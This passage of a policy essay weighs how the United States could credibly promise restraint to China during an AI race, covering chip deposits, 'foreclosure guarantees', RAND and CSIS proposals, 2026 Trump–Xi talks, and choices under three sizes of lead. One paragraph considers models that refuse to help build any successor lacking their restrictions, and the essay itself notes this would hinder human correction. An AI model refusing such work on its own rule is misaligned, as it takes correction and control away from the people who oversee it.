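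Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But American forces strong enough to dominate China might also be strong enough to take the chips back, and the deposit might lose its importance as the American economy grew. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing historical artefacts, which AI couldn't make more plentiful.

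The strongest promise, called a *foreclosure guarantee*, would remove the ability to do harm. For example, American AI models could be built without the skills to design decisive weapons, or built to reliably refuse to use those skills. Weapons could be built to work only after an enemy attack, or to switch themselves off when they enter a rival's airspace.

Nobody yet knows how to make such a guarantee reliable. China would have to confirm that the restricted models worked as described and that the United States had no secret ones. A model barred from designing weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the restriction. In principle, each model could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the restriction, but people would then find it hard to correct a mistake in the rules. The guarantee could therefore limit the choices of everyone,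 including Americans, even though it was meant to protect China's.

The type shift problem has a simple form in the model. Let c be the rival's loss from war, V its loss from domination, and p the chance that a restrained leader later turns aggressive. The rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V.

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it will accept up to a 10% risk of domination rather than fight. Suppose each new presidential term brings a 3% chance that American policy turns permanently aggressive. The total risk is about 9% over three terms and 11% over four, so an American promise could reassure the rival for 12 years but not for 16.

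Uncertainty makes the task easier. If the rival sees only a 25% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it can tolerate a 40% chance that a dominant America would turn aggressive, because the combined risk is 10%. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to last until then. For these reasons, Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible under realistic conditions than in the worst case.

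They also suggest measures that need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could claim more control over first strikes. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to a short attack carried out by AI alone. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were close.

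### Mutual restraint and riding out the transition

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a less demanding arrangement in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one country could take control of the rest. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others. It would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI.

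Mazarr wants this resilience to do what retaliatory forces did in the Cold War, when neither side could disarm the other with a first strike. But a promise not to attack AI projects most benefits the country whose project is ahead. China would give up a way to stop American dominance in exchange for protection of its own weaker project, which would be a poor bargain unless it trusted American restraint or stayed close behind. Mazarr's plan therefore fits a narrow gap much better than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

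In RAND's Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller start from the fear that an all-out AI race would itself be a serious danger. They want the United States to have a more resilient AI industry and defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it avoids disaster however AI develops. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. A country confident of surviving in second place has less reason to take desperate risks to stay first.

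However, the options Frelinger and Mueller want to keep open are America's. A more resilient United States may be calmer, but it hasn't accepted any limit on what it does to others. Their strategy could work alongside a promise of restraint but doesn't replace one.

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in its older sense of a foreign policy with fewer military commitments. They argue that China's progress in AI matters only if it threatens American territory, and that Washington should rely less on trade restrictions and more on partnerships for chips and minerals. This would give China and smaller countries more room to choose for themselves. But the next president could reverse the policy, so it would not bind anyone.

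### What the United States has promised so far

The White House accord of September 2026 is an agreement between President Trump and the heads of six companies on how the companies will govern themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

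By Patell and Guest's standards, the accord binds the United States very weakly. The companies risk some embarrassment if they ignore it, and it doesn't limit what the government may do with their models. Outside auditors could still be useful later, because a foreign government would need some independent evidence about American AI before it could trust a stronger promise.

Talks with China have gone further than many people expected. CNAS dates the improvement to May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for talks. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are nearly identical, except that Washington uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing uses "AI".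 The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that its aims were for the two countries to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Meeting these aims would reduce the risk of an accident or a false alarm, but none of them limits how far ahead either country may get or what it may do with its lead.

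After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

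Even a written version would be hard to check, since nobody outside an army can see whether an officer considered a machine's advice or just approved it. It also wouldn't address China's fear of domination, because a person could still order an attack with overwhelming AI.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. That same week he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The announcement may lead to something firmer, but so far it is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely and so reveals little about intentions.

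The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump tells Xi that their countries will never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes the type shift problem, since American presidents serve four-year terms and Chinese planners have to think about who comes next.

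America's treatment of its allies matters here because Beijing can see how Washington behaves towards countries that the United States has less reason to fear. In 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. CSIS describes overseas raids and threats of land grabs as a mark of his first year back in office. The administration also maintained that it did not need to ask Congress before bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, contrary to the stronger congressional control that Patell and Guest suggest.

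Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. KJZZ reports that he also announced penalties for companies that try. This is hard to reconcile with the government's programme for exporting AI packages. If the ban took effect, allied countries would have to use American AI through data centres on American soil, and Washington could cut off their access. The ban would also rule out deposits of chips in other countries.

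Some of Washington's conduct is more reassuring. It has extended its trade truce with China into January 2027 and still licenses some chip sales to China. But both policies are easy to reverse, and the United States has not yet accepted any limit on its use of AI that China could verify or punish it for breaking.

### Choices under three sizes of lead

How an American lead affects other countries' choices depends on how large it is and whether they can still reverse it. In one scenario, American models are six months ahead. In a second, they are two years ahead and the United States uses AI much more effectively in its economy and armed forces, but China keeps its nuclear deterrent and could catch up within a decade. In a third, the United States has a decisive strategic advantage.

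One important choice for the leader is whether to pause development to make AI safer. Suppose American laboratories pause for 12 months while Chinese ones continue at the same speed. If the United States started six months ahead, it would end up six months behind, so it would probably keep any pause short or seek China's agreement. If it started two years ahead, it would still lead by a year. With a decisive advantage, it could pause for as long as it liked, because it could make China pause too.

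China's most important option is to refuse American demands. It clearly could in the first case and probably could in the second, at least when its survival is at stake. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a fellow scholar argue, much as Fearon does, that nuclear deterrence would limit what a state could impose on others even with a massive lead in AGI. China would still have less influence over trade and technical standards, and might have to accept worse terms in smaller disputes. In the third case, it could refuse only what the United States allowed it to refuse.

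Third states get better terms when they have a good alternative supplier. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to a small country and costs 20 to provide, and China sells its own at cost, also 20. If Chinese AI is worth 90, the small country gains 70 by buying it, so the United States can charge at most 30. If Chinese AI is worth only 50, the gain is 30 and the United States can charge up to 70. If there is no other supplier, it can charge up to 100. The United States could also ask for something other than money, such as a vote at the United Nations, a military base or a change in local law. With a decisive advantage, it could demand more than 100, since it could threaten the country as well as withhold the service.

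| | Modest lead | Large but reversible lead | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Can pause briefly; a longer pause needs the rival's agreement | Can pause for a year or more, and can trade some of its lead for an agreement | Can pause, share or dominate as it chooses |
| Rival | Can catch up, copy, bargain or refuse | Can still deter an attack and try to catch up, but has less influence over the rules | Keeps only the choices the leader permits |
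| Third states | Can play two suppliers off against each other | Can switch supplier, but at a high price | Cannot switch or refuse without the leader's consent |

"The leader" in the table means whoever controls American AI, which may be a president, a few officials or a company. Other Americans could lose choices too if courts, voters and Congress had no say in how the leader used a decisive advantage.

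Ikenberry's bargain best suits the middle column, where a country has a large but reversible lead. Such a country has something valuable to offer, a reason to want rules that will outlast its lead, and rivals that can still punish it for breaking them. A country with a modest lead has less to offer. Once a country has a decisive advantage, it no longer needs anyone's agreement, so any binding promise has to be in place before then. But governments may not know which column describes them, and a leader that believes it will soon have a decisive advantage has a reason to delay the promise.
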